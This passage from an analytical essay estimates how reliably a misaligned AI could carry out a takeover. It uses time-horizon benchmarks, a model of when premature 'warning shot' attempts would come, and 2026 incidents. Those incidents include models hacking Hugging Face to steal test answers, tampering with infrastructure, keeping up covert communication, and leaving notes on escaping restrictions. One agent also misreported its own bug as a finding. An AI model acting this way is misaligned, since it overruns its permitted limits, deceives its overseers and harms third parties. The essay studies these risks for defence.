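Human opposition lowers the agent's chance of success again. If people have a 2% chance at each step of discovering the plan and stopping it, there is only a 13% chance that they fail to stop it over 100 steps. The agent that repairs most of its errors then succeeds about 12% of the time.

Mistakes also help people discover the plan, even if the agent repairs them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes one error on average in a 100-step plan. If half of its errors give it away, it stays hidden for the whole plan only about 61% of the time, however good its repairs are. It can also repair only some errors, such as a faulty program, and not others, such as a message sent to the wrong general.

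Nobody knows what the real figures would be. People miss things too, and they have less time to react to a plan that runs quickly. But the calculation shows why noticing mistakes matters about as much as avoiding them, and why a system that does well unopposed might still fail against opponents.

### How long a task current systems can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures something close to reliability over long tasks, called the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who proposed the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than two hours, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two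 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 50% chance of success is far too low for most plans. If a model with a 27-hour horizon fails at a constant rate, its chance of success halves with every 27 hours the task would take a person. It would complete tasks of about nine hours 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. It would complete a month's work, about 160 hours, less than 2% of the time. These figures are rough, because METR fits a curve with a different shape. If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach a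 year's work, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years. A model with that horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's estimates of human working time would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62 hours.

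Equal proportional increases in task length also do not add equal difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

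Horizons seem to be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both sets of figures may be accurate for the work they cover, since the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, but a takeover would be messier than either.

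### Work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

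In an earlier round of tests, GPT-6 Astra made an error that nobody repaired. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked it to carry out a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed those models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This corresponds to a low value of *r* in the calculation above, because the agent had evidence of its mistake and misread it. During a long plan, it would have based its next steps on the false finding.

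The leading models in that October round had met only 65% of the requirements, so the best score rose considerably within a few weeks. Epoch had also removed one task, making simple charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

METR found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress in programming and mathematics but warned that it might not extend to tasks that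 are harder to check.

Acting against people who resist is different from most of these tests. Software that fails a test stays the same until the next attempt, and the error message is usually accurate. Opponents may hide what they know, lie about it, or change their defences after the first failure. An agent that has persuaded an official to cooperate can't run a test to find out whether the official is pretending. A failed attempt to bribe an official could also end the plan, whereas failing a benchmark has no consequences for the agent.

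Some hostile tasks do have checkable results, though. A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and can practise on copies of the target system. We should therefore expect AI systems to become reliable at hacking well before they become reliable at politics or war. A plan that needs all three is limited by the one the system is worst at, unless the system can use its strengths to avoid the parts it does badly, for example by paying people to do them. Its opponents can also use AI, and neither side needs to be perfect, because the outcome depends on whose errors do more damage.

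### Attempts that come too early

Unreliable systems might also protect people by giving them a warning, often called a warning shot. A flawed system with a harmful goal might attempt a takeover long before it could succeed, fail visibly and alert everyone. The first attempt would come from whichever system most overestimated its chances, though people who fear a takeover tend to think about the most capable system, which would make few mistakes.

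Suppose that 1,000 AI systems secretly want to take over and that each needs ten years to prepare. None of them knows how long it needs, so each makes its own estimate and attacks after that many years. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Most of the systems would be reasonably well prepared, but the first attack would come after only about three and a half years on average. With 100 systems, the first attack would come after about five years, with ten after about seven, and with three after a little over eight.

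Waiting is risky for these systems too, because people might replace them or another AI with different goals might take control first. Developers also build weaker systems before stronger ones, so the systems with the worst judgement have the first chance to act. The warning could also come from a person or an AI with a smaller ambition, such as robbing a bank or seizing control of a company. These are much easier than ruling humanity, so someone would probably succeed at them earlier, and everyone would see what the technology could do.

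The calculation assumes that the systems misjudge their chances independently, which copies of one model would not do. If three quarters of the variance in the estimates comes from a misjudgement that all 1,000 systems share, the first attack comes after nearly seven years on average. The calculation also assumes that the time needed stays at ten years. If new systems need much less time than old ones, a well-prepared new system could attack before any of the overconfident early systems had revealed the danger.

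A failed attempt to dominate humanity is a useful warning only if people understand it. An incompetent attempt could look like an ordinary bug or malware, or people might conclude from it that rogue AI is easy to defeat. Developers might repair the fault that exposed the system and leave its goal unchanged. Later systems would be more capable and might have read about the earlier failures. A long series of increasingly harmful attacks would be hard to misread, but a sudden jump in abilities could cut the series short.

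### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a warning shot so far. In July 2026, Hugging Face said it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI then announced that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). The models had been taking a test of their hacking skills.

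Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes the models' multistep effort to steal the answers to the test, which involved "tens of thousands of automated actions" by Hugging Face's count. Even if each action had a 99.99% chance of success, 20,000 actions would all succeed only about 14% of the time. The models therefore probably recovered from many failures, or took many actions that the intrusion did not depend on.

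In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that a very capable research model, used only internally, was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also covers tampering with the company's infrastructure and unauthorised communication, including a message board that came back after a wipe. Communication that resumes after an interruption is another sign that the behaviour is organised around some purpose.

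Commentators disagree about what that purpose was. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that AI models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a LessWrong post, argues that the models broke their instructions to get a higher apparent score, rather than following them too literally. It cites the public versions of the test's prompts, which strictly limit both the target and the permitted methods. Clearer limits in training might solve much of the problem if Cappos is right, but by the post's account the models ignored clear limits they already had.

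*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on *Astral Codex Ten*, treats the attack as a case of a misaligned AI going rogue, even after considering that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, that the test environment may have had flaws, and that models had been cheating on benchmarks for years. That seems right, but the models were only trying to get a good result on one test, and once they had the answers, they had no obvious use for control over anyone. The incident is strong evidence that a misaligned system can coordinate a long series of actions, but weak evidence that such a system would aim to rule people.

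The Hugging Face incident also supports both sides of the argument about warning shots. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August, as Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. But people had missed or misread smaller warnings before then. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, the models had probed their surroundings and communicated more and more often during training, and had not hidden it very well. In ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI admits that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response".

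A second incident followed within weeks of the new safeguards. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. The model could have stumbled on a gap or searched for one, and these facts alone don't show which. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop work over an incident much smaller than an attack on another company.

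Other reports are harder to classify. ITPro also reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own AI systems had gone rogue, which could describe either a confused agent or a determined one. The LessWrong post about the models' instructions cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes explaining how other agents could free themselves from internal restrictions. This looks organised, because the notes are useful only if another agent later acts on them. In separate tests, monitoring systems became disconnected, which could have been deliberate or accidental. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the notes or the disconnections were related to the attack on Hugging Face.

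### Disaster without a plan

An error can do enormous harm without any plan. In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, for example, Huemer himself calls accidental war a real risk that people must take care to avoid. A system that manages deliveries could also start an epidemic by sending a dangerous virus to the wrong laboratory. Neither accident requires a harmful goal, or any goal beyond the assigned task.

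Although a long plan may need every step to succeed, a single failure may be enough to cause an accident, so the risk of an accident grows with the number of decisions. A system that makes the right decision 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions. If a military system checks for incoming missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in ten million checks, it has about a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year and about a 65% chance in twenty years.

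An independent check can keep a false alarm from leading to a war. If the check catches 99% of false alarms, the chance that one gets through in a given year falls from about 5% to about 0.05%. A second copy of the same software would be a much poorer check, because it would probably make the same systematic errors. A person is more independent, but can catch a false alarm only if they have time to act and are paying attention. The backup operator in the Uber car was not paying attention.
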